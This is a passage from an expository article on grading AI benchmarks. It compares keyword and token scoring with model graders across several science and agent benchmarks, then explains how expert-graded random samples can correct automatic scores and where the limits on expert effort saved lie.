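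Models generally scored highest on multiple choice, lower on free-form questions and lowest on numerical ones. This order doesn't show that they are worst at estimating sizes, because multiple choice lets a model guess and a numerical score depends on how wide a range the experts accept. If the true value is 40, a prediction of 46 passes with a range of 30 to 50 but fails with a range of 38 to 42. The formats also cover different experiments, some of which may be harder to predict. Asking about the same experiments in all three formats would separate these effects.

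BioASQ, an annual challenge in biomedical question answering, comes closer to this. For many of its questions, a system must give both an "exact" answer, which is yes or no, a name or a list of names, and an "ideal" answer, which is a short paragraph. The organisers compare exact answers with a key. They score ideal answers by ROUGE and also have experts read them. In newer benchmarks, a model does this more expensive part of the grading instead of people.

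A paragraph's ROUGE score can differ sharply from experts' ratings of it. Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B*, report that in the previous year's challenge, one of their systems had a high ROUGE F1 score but poor ratings from the human evaluators, and that the opposite also happened. Adding a summarising step lowered ROUGE recall and raised F1 only slightly, but greatly improved the human ratings. The drop in recall is consistent with that metric's known bias towards longer answers. These findings come from one team's experience with its own systems, and the paper gives no figures for them.

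Olympiad problems can go in the part of a benchmark that a model scores. *ScienceArena* (2026) grades recent olympiad exams in physics, chemistry and biology with the official marking schemes, which give credit for correct steps. Its model grader came within one point of the experts' total score on two exams. Errors on individual steps could cancel out in a total, but ScienceArena compares models with medal standards, which depend on the total. A final answer is easier to verify, but checking only that gives zero both to a student who made one slip in the last line and to one who wrote nothing.

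### Both scores for every answer

*XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same answers both a token score and a model-graded score. It has 8,598 conversations, with 52,582 questions in total, that combine up to four fields, such as chemistry and finance. The main scores are token recall and token F1. For questions that aren't multiple choice, the program compares the answer with three model-written reference answers and keeps the best score. Three model graders also score each answer from 0 to 1, and the answer counts as correct if the average score is at least 0.6.

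Gong and colleagues prefer token scores because anyone can audit and reproduce them. They added the model graders because token scoring can mark synonyms and equivalent numbers as wrong. The table compares the two kinds of score, averaged over the tested models.

| Fields combined | Token recall | Accepted by model graders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3 | 37.1 |
| 2 | 28.0 | 33.0 |
| 3 | 24.1 | 29.0 |
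| 4 | 21.9 | 26.8 |

Both scores fall by a little under a third as the number of fields in a question rises from one to four. Gong and colleagues conclude that token recall is a stricter measure of the same failure. The similar declines do support their main finding that models perform worse as questions combine more fields, because they make it less likely that wording alone caused the drop.

The two columns have different units, so comparing them doesn't show that token recall is stricter. The model graders' column gives the share of answers accepted, while token recall is the average share of reference words found. A recall of 31.3% could mean that about a third of answers contain every reference word, or that every answer contains about a third of them. The benchmark also counts a whole conversation as a success if average recall reaches 0.5, so a model could pass by including half the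 expected words each time.

The table also does not show that the two graders would rank models in the same order. Some individual models' token scores on the questions that the benchmark classes as deterministic are hard to believe.

| Model | Recall, one field | F1, one field | Recall, four fields | F1, four fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 63.8 | 65.7 | 29.5 | 26.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.4 | 22.4 | 41.0 | 19.5 |
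| GPT-5.2 | 30.8 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.4 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.8 | 16.3 | 20.9 | 5.5 |

Mixtral, an open model from 2023, has more than twice GPT-5.2's recall on questions that combine four fields. Even Llama-3.2-3B, small enough to run on a phone, scores slightly higher than GPT-5.2. Gong and colleagues credit the success of Mixtral and Qwen3-Next to their architecture, in which each token uses only some of the network's parameters. Answer length and wording seem a more likely explanation, at least for Mixtral. On single-field questions, Mixtral and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same F1, but Mixtral's recall is 26 points higher. This happens when a model uses more of the expected words but also adds many others.

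The model graders' scores for each model tested could be used to check this explanation, but the published comparison averages over all the models. The graders also need checking. Their prompt describes scores from 0.4 to 0.6 as partially correct "but has obvious errors or omissions", yet an average of exactly 0.6 counts as correct. The paper's section on calibrating the graders gives thresholds and weights but no comparison with human verdicts.

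The main advantage of scoring every answer both ways is that researchers can examine the ones on which the graders disagree. Converting token recall to a pass or fail gives four possible combinations of grades.

| Matching | Model grader | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | The answer is correct, or both graders followed a wrong reference |
| Rejects | Accepts | The answer is correct but worded differently, or the model grader is too lenient |
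| Accepts | Rejects | The answer is false but uses the right terms, or the model grader missed an equivalence |
| Rejects | Rejects | The answer is wrong, or the reference leaves out a valid alternative |

The two middle rows can cancel out in an average, as they largely did in Basu's study of clinical records. Similar averages therefore don't show that a benchmark's graders agree. Its developers should publish the number of answers in each row for each tested model, and have experts read some answers from each row.

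When two graders score different questions, a gap between the scores doesn't show that the graders disagree. If a model scores 77% on short answers and 25% on research problems, the gap could come from the questions, the skills they require, the graders or the pass mark.

### Adding the scores with weights

KnowU-Bench tests AI agents that operate a phone for a user. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, use 192 tasks: 42 with explicit instructions, 86 that depend on the user's preferences, such as "order lunch", and 64 in which the agent has to decide whether to act at all. A program checks facts such as whether an order exists or a message went to the right person. A model grades qualities such as how well the result fits the user's preferences. The score for a task is

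*S* = *λ*·*S*(rules) + (1 − *λ*)·*S*(model)

where *λ* is between 0 and 1. Tasks that a program can check completely have *λ* = 1, and tasks that depend only on judgment have *λ* = 0. For tasks that need both, the benchmark gives more weight to the model when more of the requirements concern preferences. (The paper says that *λ* itself rises with the share of such requirements, which would do the opposite, so this is probably a slip.)

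Agents can fail in very different ways and still get the same total. With *λ* = 0.6, an agent that places a valid order but gets only half marks for the user's tastes scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. An agent that chooses the perfect meal but meets only two thirds of the checkable requirements, perhaps because it sent the meal to the wrong address, also scores 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.

KnowU-Bench partly avoids this problem by counting a task as a success only if *S* is above 0.99. With *λ* = 0.6, this requires a score above 0.983 from the rules and above 0.975 from the model, so in practice both graders have to accept. The weights hardly affect the success rate, but they do affect the average score, and the two measures can rank agents differently. On the 43 hard preference tasks, Seed 2.0 Pro succeeded 27.9% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20.9%, but Gemini's average score was 0.75 and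 Seed's was 0.57, because Gemini scored higher on the tasks it failed. The difference in success is only three tasks, so it's weak evidence that Seed is better.

Four experts rated 26 recorded attempts, and the combined score was closer to their average rating than the rule-based score alone was. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two graders complement each other. The result supports adding a model to the rules, but the comparison doesn't include the model alone, so it can't show that the combined score is better than the model's.

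A weighted sum is much riskier when the non-model score comes from keywords. KnowU-Bench's rules inspect the state of the phone, so an agent can't pass by mentioning an order it never placed. Keyword recall lacks this protection, and in the earlier aspirin example it gave full marks to a false claim and none to a correct paraphrase. Even if the model grader scores both correctly, a sum with equal weights gives each answer 0.5. If keywords have more than half the weight, the false answer scores higher than the correct one.

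### Pooling the tiers

Averaging over all of a benchmark's questions also weights the tiers, by the number of questions in each. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on FrontierScience's Olympiad track and 25% on its Research track. Pooling the 160 public questions would give 57.5%, and weighting the tracks equally would give 51%. OpenAI chose the public questions from more than 500 Olympiad and 200 Research candidates. If GPT-5.2 had the same score on each track across all the candidates, its pooled score would be about 62%. None of these figures is a better estimate of scientific ability than the others, because they differ only in how much weight each track gets.

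The choice of weights can also decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A leads by six points on the Olympiad track, which has 100 questions, and model B leads by eight on the Research track, which has 60. If the tracks are weighted by number of questions, A leads overall by 0.625 × 6 − 0.375 × 8 = 0.75 points. If they are weighted equally, B leads by one point. FrontierScience avoids this by reporting the tracks separately.

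The two percentages also mean different things. An Olympiad answer is right or wrong, whereas a Research answer passes if it gets at least seven points out of ten. Moving that pass mark would change the 25% Research score even if the answers stayed the same. Multiple-choice scores differ again, because a model that guesses among four options gets about 25% on average. Pooling the scores makes sense if each question's score means roughly the same thing and the mix of questions resembles the work that users care about. A company that mostly needs short factual answers could reasonably give them more weight, provided it chose the weights before seeing the results.

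Brain Researcher, a system that helps AI agents analyse brain scans, has benchmarks that should not be pooled. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with and without the system. One benchmark has 60 tasks about choosing the right analysis tool. It compares each choice with a hidden target, and model graders also accept equivalent routes. The system raised first-choice accuracy on these tasks from 23.3% to 93.6%. Another benchmark has 50 separate questions about citing evidence. For an answer to be verified, two of three model graders must agree that the cited evidence can be found and supports the claim. The system raised the share of verified answers from 4.6% to 22.0%.

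The researchers warn readers to compare results only within each panel of their summary figure, because the denominators and scoring rules differ. The system usually picks the right tool (93.6%) but supports only a minority of its claims (22.0%), and averaging the two scores would make it look moderately reliable. The tool-choice score may be somewhat inflated, because one of the paper's authors helped write the targets, and the researchers acknowledge that the targets may share vocabulary with the system's own list of tools.

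One of their case studies shows how much an average can obscure even when every item has the same scoring rule. The researchers tested a hypothesis about schizophrenia with 24 combinations of analysis choices, and 12 supported it. Support depended entirely on how they measured brain connectivity. The hypothesis held in every combination that used either of two measures and in none that used the other two. An earlier version of this analysis had counted significant results in either direction as support, which made the support look almost universal. An automated reviewer missed this error, and a person found it by reading the code and the outputs.

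### Do the usual reasons hold up?

Benchmarks usually include a cheap tier for cost, reproducibility, coverage and validity. Cost is the weakest of these reasons for science benchmarks the size of SciPredict, which cost $336,000 to build and took 7,380 hours of expert time, or about $830 and 18 hours per task. Its 15 models produce 6,075 answers in one pass. Grading them all with GPT-6.2 Astra, using a twelve-item rubric and one call per answer, would cost about $400 at the price calculated earlier. Having a program grade the multiple-choice and numerical questions would save only part of that.

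Scoring every answer by both keyword matching and a grading model saves no money, because the model still has to grade every answer. A weighted sum of the two scores saves money only on tasks where the model's score has zero weight. Grading everything with a model can still be inexpensive. If XDomainBench's 14 models answered all 52,582 questions and three GPT-6 Luna graders scored each answer, the 2.2 million calls would cost about $440, even at the length assumed earlier for a rubric criterion.

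Reproducibility is a better reason to score one part by matching. Anybody can recompute SciPredict's multiple-choice and numerical scores, or XDomainBench's token scores, from the stored answers and the key. FrontierScience loses this advantage on its Olympiad track by grading with GPT-5, although many of those answers are numbers or expressions that a symbolic checker could compare. A weighted sum of the two parts also loses it, because the total changes whenever the model grader changes, unless the benchmark publishes each part's score separately. But a reproducible score isn't necessarily accurate, and recomputing XDomainBench's token scores would still rank Mixtral above GPT-5.2.

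The strongest argument for giving different questions to different graders is that it lets a benchmark cover more skills. SciPredict can test whether a model estimates an effect's size and whether it can explain the result, and a model can have either skill without the other. There is good evidence that such formats measure different abilities. Chandak and colleagues found that choosing the right option poorly predicted writing the right answer to the same problem. A second score on the same answer doesn't extend coverage this way, because it adds no questions.

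The validity of a score, meaning whether it measures the skill it is named for, depends on what the matched questions ask for. A matched number is good evidence that a model can calculate that number, but much weaker evidence that it understands the science. A benchmark can test whether the two skills go together by asking for a short answer and an explanation to the same question, as BioASQ does, and then checking how often a correct short answer comes with a false explanation. If this is rare, the short answers could stand in for many of the explanations, but otherwise the benchmark should report the two skills separately.

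None of these benchmarks combines a large set of explanations scored by keywords with a smaller set graded by a model. SciPredict uses a program to grade letters and numbers, and KnowU-Bench uses rules to inspect a device. XDomainBench comes closest because its main scores use word overlap on free answers, but its rankings are the least believable of the group. These examples support using a cheap tier for questions with tightly limited answers, but not for grading explanations by the terms they contain.

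### LifeSciBench's rubrics for every task

OpenAI's LifeSciBench, by contrast, has no tier scored by matching. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes 750 tasks from 173 scientists, with 19,020 rubric criteria, or about 25 per task. The grader checks each criterion separately, and an answer passes if it earns 70% of the points. According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), many of these tasks can't be graded on the final answer alone, because a response can reach the right conclusion but overlook a serious limitation of the experiment.

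Grading every task with a rubric allows the benchmark to include realistic work. One task is to judge whether a study in mice supports testing an antibody against Alzheimer's disease, and the rubric gives points for recognising what the mouse model leaves out. Keyword matching would be poor at detecting this kind of negative claim. Rubrics also give partial credit. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life-science model, earned 57.6% of the points on average but passed only 36.1% of the tasks.

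The extra cost of grading is modest. With 19,020 criteria, grading one answer per task from each of the five tested models requires 95,100 judgments. If each judgment took a separate call of the length assumed earlier, grading would cost about $19 with Luna or $1,500 with Astra. Tasks with long answers would cost more to grade, but writing the criteria must have cost far more than applying them.

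Every part of the benchmark depends on the grader. Liu and colleagues say they compared automated scores with experts' scores on a sample of responses, but they publish no agreement figures and don't name the grading model. Approval from the 453 outside reviewers was above 96% on every question, but they rated the quality of the tasks, not how accurately the grader marked the answers.

This matters for the comparison between OpenAI's own models. GPT-Rosalind's largest gains over GPT-5.5 were on criteria about explaining mechanisms (8.6 points), designing experiments (7.9) and critique or validation (7.8). On criteria that required an exact sequence or construct, the gain was 0.1 points. GPT-Rosalind may have better scientific judgment without being better at exact construction. But a grader biased toward its style would produce the same pattern, since style can affect a verdict on an explanation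 much more easily than a verdict on a DNA sequence. Publishing the comparison between the grader and experts separately for each tested model would help settle this.

The grader also applies very different standards under one pass mark. GPT-Rosalind passed 14.8% of tasks with numerical answers and 24.0% of tasks requiring a sequence or structure. OpenAI says stricter grading of exact answers may explain part of the gap, since a small difference in calculation or formatting can make a response fail. Using the same type of grader throughout makes an overall score more natural for LifeSciBench than for FrontierScience, but it doesn't make all the points equivalent.

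Rubrics can also reward listing candidates, just as keyword recall does. In one task, the response must name the one or two most promising targeted therapies for a cervical cancer patient. The published part of the rubric gives points for naming each of five targets and for recommending drugs against two of them. A response that follows the instruction and discusses only those two can earn at most 61 of the 76 points shown. That would still pass, but a response that mentioned all five could score higher. A reviewer could catch this by calculating the maximum score for a response that follows the instruction exactly.

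A program could check some of LifeSciBench's criteria without making the tasks narrower. In a task about joining three pieces of DNA, the rubric requires specific four-base overhangs, such as AAGC, and 18-base primer regions. Checking these strings for exact matches would be cheaper and more reliable than using a model to grade them. The program would need to read the strings from labelled fields, though, because searching the whole response would accept many wrong answers. A response containing 300 random bases has about a 70% chance of including any particular four-base string. One of the required 18-base regions also appears at the start of a sequence given in the question, so a response could match it by copying the question.

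A benchmark built this way would use one rubric per task, with a program checking the exact strings and numbers and a model checking the rest. Its developers could publish the program's results separately so that outsiders could reproduce them. They could also require the essential strings to be correct, so that a good explanation couldn't compensate for a primer that doesn't work.

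## Correcting keyword scores with a graded sample

A benchmark can still use keyword scores for explanations if experts grade a random sample of the same answers. A program scores every answer by keywords, and the sample shows how much too low or too high those scores are on average. Adjusting the keyword average by that amount corrects it, but the keyword scores for individual answers are no more reliable.

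### The estimator

Let *k* be an answer's keyword score and *y* its accurate grade, both 0 or 1. If a program scores *N* answers and experts grade a random sample of *n*, then

corrected score = mean of *k* over *N* answers + mean of (*y* − *k*) over *n* graded answers

The keywords' average error enters the two terms with opposite signs and cancels, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the keywords are. If the two sets of answers are independent, its variance is

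Var(*k*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *k*)/*n*

and its standard error is the square root of that. Suppose the keywords accept 52% of 10,000 answers, and experts grade 300.

| | Keywords accept | Keywords reject |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 150 (50%) | 33 (11%) |
| Experts reject | 6 (2%) | 111 (37%) |

Keyword matching wrongly rejects 11% of the sampled answers and wrongly accepts 2%, so the correction is 0.09 and the corrected score is 0.61. The variance of *y* − *k* is 0.11 + 0.02 − 0.09² = 0.122, which gives a standard error of √(0.250/10,000 + 0.122/300) = 0.021. The 300 expert grades alone give a standard error of 0.028. Without the keyword scores, experts would have to grade about 550 answers to reach 0.021.

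The 300 answers usually come from the same 10,000, so the two terms are not quite independent, but this changes the standard error by less than 0.001. Scoring more answers by keywords would hardly reduce the standard error, because Var(*k*)/*N* is only 6% of the variance.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) and extended it to medians and regression coefficients. For a simple average, it is the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. The confidence intervals are valid however inaccurate the predictions (here, the keyword scores) are, but bad predictions make them wider.

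Another method estimates the grader's recall and false-positive rate from the sample, then solves the measured-score formula for the true accuracy. It also gives 0.61 here. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these two rates in its estimate and lets them differ between groups of answers. That could help if keyword matching works well for gene names but badly for mechanisms.

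### Weighting the keyword score

The plain correction can be worse than ignoring the keywords. Suppose a better model is right 90% of the time, and keyword matching still wrongly rejects 11% of its answers and wrongly accepts 2%. The variance of *y* − *k* is still 0.122, but the variance of *y* has fallen to 0.09, so subtracting the keyword score adds noise.

The remedy is to multiply *k* by a weight *λ* in both terms. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed *λ*, and its variance is lowest when

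*λ* = Cov(*y*, *k*) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) · Var(*k*))

The table gives standard errors for both models, with 300 expert grades each.

| True accuracy | Experts alone | Plain correction | Weighted correction | Best *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.38 |

When *N* is much larger than *n*, the best weight reduces the number of expert grades needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the keyword scores and the expert grades. The correlation is 0.75 for the first model, which gives a 56% reduction, and 0.52 for the second, which gives a 27% reduction.

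Real word-overlap scores have reduced grading costs much less. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied the correction to summaries and to answers from MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset, and it cut the cost of human grading by only 7% to 13%. Of 1,455 distinct MS MARCO answers, 56% were correct but had a ROUGE-L score below 0.5, so a low score was weak evidence that an answer was wrong. For one system, the correlation between ROUGE-L and human judgment was 0.31, which squares to about 0.10.

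Disagreement among the human graders also limited the saving, because no automatic score can predict random differences between people. Chaganty and colleagues estimated that without this noise, the same metrics would have made each human grade worth 1.4 to 1.7 grades, instead of the 1.08 to 1.15 they achieved. Clearer grading rules may therefore reduce the number of human grades needed as much as better keywords would.

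Machine translation provides newer evidence. For *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) took six datasets in which people had scored every translation, hid most of the scores, and tried to recover the differences between systems. The confidence intervals narrowed slightly with BLEU, a word-overlap metric, and much more with MetricX, a trained metric.

The paper also tests GEMBA, a language-model grader. The 95% intervals from its uncorrected scores were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Correction raised this to close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone. This is good evidence that the method works when the sample is random and the human scores are the standard.

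### What the sample has to satisfy

Experts have to grade a random sample, not the answers that look most interesting. If they graded only answers that the keywords had rejected, the average gap in the example would be 33/144 = 0.23 instead of 0.09. Disputed answers help find faults in a grader, but they can't be used to estimate the correction unless the calculation accounts for how they were chosen.

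Researchers also have to finalize the keyword list before they see the sample. If they read the 300 answers, add the missing synonyms and then use the same 300 to calculate the correction, the new synonyms will remove a larger share of the errors from the sample than from the other 9,700 answers. The correction will then be too small, so a revised list needs a new sample.

Each tested model needs its own correction. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, the right corrections are 0.151 for model A and 0.026 for model B. A shared correction, whatever its size, would leave the weaker model B ahead. Grading 300 answers from each of 20 models requires 6,000 expert grades, which would cost $12,000 at the two minutes per answer and $60 an hour assumed earlier.

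Even then, the method is better at estimating a model's accuracy than at distinguishing models with similar accuracy. If two models each have a standard error of 0.021 and the errors are independent, a lead of less than about six points could be due to chance. Detecting a two-point lead would take several thousand grades per model. Grading both models' answers to the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise. In the translation data, using different questions for each system raised the variance of the corrected difference by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

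Small samples can also make the results look more certain than they are, because the same few grades determine both the weight and the standard error. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the usual significance test found false differences too often when there were few human scores. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences, was more reliable but less likely to detect real differences.

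The grades used as the standard must be trustworthy. If *y* comes from a language model, the method corrects the keyword score towards the model's grades rather than the experts'. If the model's average score is five points higher than the experts', the corrected score will be five points too high, and its confidence interval won't account for this error. A smaller sample graded by experts is still needed to correct the model's grades.

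Keyword matching may be unnecessary when an expert-graded sample is available. At the price calculated earlier, GPT-6 Luna can grade 10,000 short answers against a reference for less than a dollar. If Luna wrongly accepted 3% of the answers and wrongly rejected 2%, correcting its scores with 200 expert grades would give a standard error of about 0.017, which is lower than keyword matching gives with 300 expert grades.

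Keyword scoring makes more sense when each model grade is expensive, as with long agent transcripts. A benchmark could then score all 10,000 answers by keywords, have a leading model grade 2,000, and have experts grade a separate 200. It would add one correction for the difference between keyword scores and model grades, and another for the difference between model and expert grades. With the error rates used above, the standard error would be about 0.018.

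### The limit on savings at the frontier

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that in some cases no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert grades needed by more than half, no matter how many answers the grader scores. This limit applies when the grader agrees with the experts no more often than the tested model answers correctly, and both rates are at least 50%. It holds because the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts' is then at most one half.

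For example, if a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 90% right, 100 of its answers are wrong. A grader that agrees with experts 90% of the time also makes 100 errors. Even if it rejects all 100 wrong answers, its errors must then be 100 right answers that it also rejects, so half of its rejections are false. The squared correlation between its grades and the experts' is 0.44, so each expert grade combined with the grader is worth at most 1.8 expert grades used alone.

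Dorner and colleagues also proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the weighted correction has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator that treats the questions as interchangeable. Another formula therefore can't overcome the limit unless it uses more information about the questions.

The limit does not apply to the first keyword example, because the keywords agree with the experts on 87% of answers and the model is right on only 61%. Each expert grade in that example is as useful as 2.2 would be without the keyword scores. The limit does apply to the model that is right 90% of the time, and there each expert grade is only as useful as 1.35. An automatic grader therefore saves fewer expert grades as the tested models improve, unless it improves too.

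By symmetry, the limit also applies to very hard tests, where right answers are as rare as grading errors. If a model solves 5% of the problems and the grader misjudges 5% of its answers, the grader can at best halve the expert work.

The limit is higher for better graders. If a grader makes *ε* times as many errors as the tested model, where *ε* is at most 1, it can reduce the number of expert grades needed by a factor of at most 2/*ε*. A grader that makes a quarter as many errors could in principle save seven eighths of the expert grades. Comparing an answer with a reference is usually much easier than answering the question, so a reference-based grader can often save more than half.

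The paper's experiments used graders without that advantage. On MMLU, the grader answered each multiple-choice question itself and accepted the tested model's answer if the two matched. The possible gain stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models of the time graded the far weaker Llama-2 7B. On MT-Bench, the gain with GPT-4 came close to two in some cases but never reached it. Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the gain stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

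A grader with a high agreement rate may not save any expert grades. For example, a grader that accepts every answer has a high agreement rate when most answers are correct. To estimate how many expert grades a grader will save, authors need to know how strongly its grades correlate with expert grades on each tested model's answers.

### PRECISE and the ranking of search systems

In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) used the correction to choose between versions of an Amazon shopping search in India. Many customers typed Hindi words in Latin script, and two versions used a language model to rewrite such queries in English. The researchers estimated precision at *K*, the share of the top *K* results that are relevant. People labelled the results for 100 queries in two hours, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged the results for another 8,400.

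The standard method needs one predicted score per query, but Claude judged each product separately. PRECISE therefore averages the score over every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant products among the top *K* (2⁴ = 16 patterns for four results), weighting each pattern by its probability. For precision at *K*, this gives the same result as averaging the *K* products' probabilities of being relevant.

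On a public shopping dataset, adding Claude's judgments to 30 human-labelled queries reduced the standard error from 4.45 points to 3.50. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) repeats this result. The reduction would make 30 labels with Claude's judgments about as precise as 48 labels alone. But another table in the full paper gives a standard error of 4.45 for apparently the same set-up, which would mean no gain. That table also gives 3.45 with only 300 judged queries, so some gain is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

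In a later live test with customers, the first version raised daily sales by 4.07% and the second by 1.74%. Divekar and Majumder say that PRECISE had correctly identified the best version, but their table supports this only partly. It compares the versions in six ways, using three values of *K* and two definitions of relevance, and the corrected estimates put the first version ahead in three of them. The 100 human-labelled queries alone put it ahead in all six, while Claude's uncorrected scores were always higher for the second version. The corrected estimates consistently put both versions ahead of the existing search, a larger difference than the one between the two versions.

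### Choosing which answers to grade, and how often

A simple way to get more from an expert budget is to sample accepted and rejected answers separately. In the first keyword example, the keywords are wrong on about 4% of the answers they accept and 23% of those they reject, so expert grades are more useful on the rejected ones. Experts could grade 100 accepted answers and 200 rejected ones. The estimate is then

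0.52 × (share of accepted answers that are correct) + 0.48 × (share of rejected answers that are correct)

which again gives 0.61, now with a standard error of about 0.018. This is slightly better than the weighted correction, with no *λ* to choose. The choice within each group still has to be random.

With a model grader, one must also decide how many times to grade each answer. A model's scores vary more on some answers than on others, so the algorithm in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) first grades every answer a few times and estimates the variance of each answer's scores. It then repeatedly regrades the answer with the largest estimated variance divided by the number of grades so far.

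The test used 1,000 answers, with 30 stored scores per answer from each of two small models. Error was measured against the model's own average score, and the figures here are the largest error on any single answer. About 50,000 adaptive calls did roughly as well as 100,000 calls spread evenly. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, the error was 0.265 with 50,000 adaptive calls and 0.291 with 100,000 even ones. For its complexity scores, the even calls did better, with an error of 0.320 against 0.368 for the adaptive calls.

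Repeated grading is useful when every individual score matters, as it might in an exam. A benchmark average needs far fewer repeats, because random errors on different answers largely cancel out. If some answers still have no grade, grading a new one reduces the average's error more than regrading an old one. Repeated grading also assumes that the model's errors average to zero, so it can't correct a grader that always accepts the same false claim.

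*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose which answers experts should grade to check a model grader. The method draws 20 random subsets of the answers and measures how well the grader agrees with other models on each. Experts then grade only the subset where this agreement is closest to the agreement on the full set. The idea is that a subset with typical agreement between models will also have typical agreement between the grader and experts.

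The tests covered five graders and 15 sets of human ratings, with 5 to 50 expert-rated items at a time. The average error in the estimated agreement was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and experts needed to rate 32.5% fewer items for the same accuracy. In a medical example, using 25 ratings instead of 50 saved $1,041.67, at five minutes per rating and $500 an hour.

However, the method beat random selection in only about 54% of individual trials. With 50 ratings, it did so in 47% to 53% of trials, depending on the measure of agreement, so most of its benefit is for very small samples.

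Metric Match also estimates something different from the correction, namely how closely a grader's scores follow human ratings. Unell and colleagues deliberately accept bias in this estimate to reduce its typical error. The method could help benchmark authors decide whether to use a grader, but they would still need a random sample to correct the benchmark's score.
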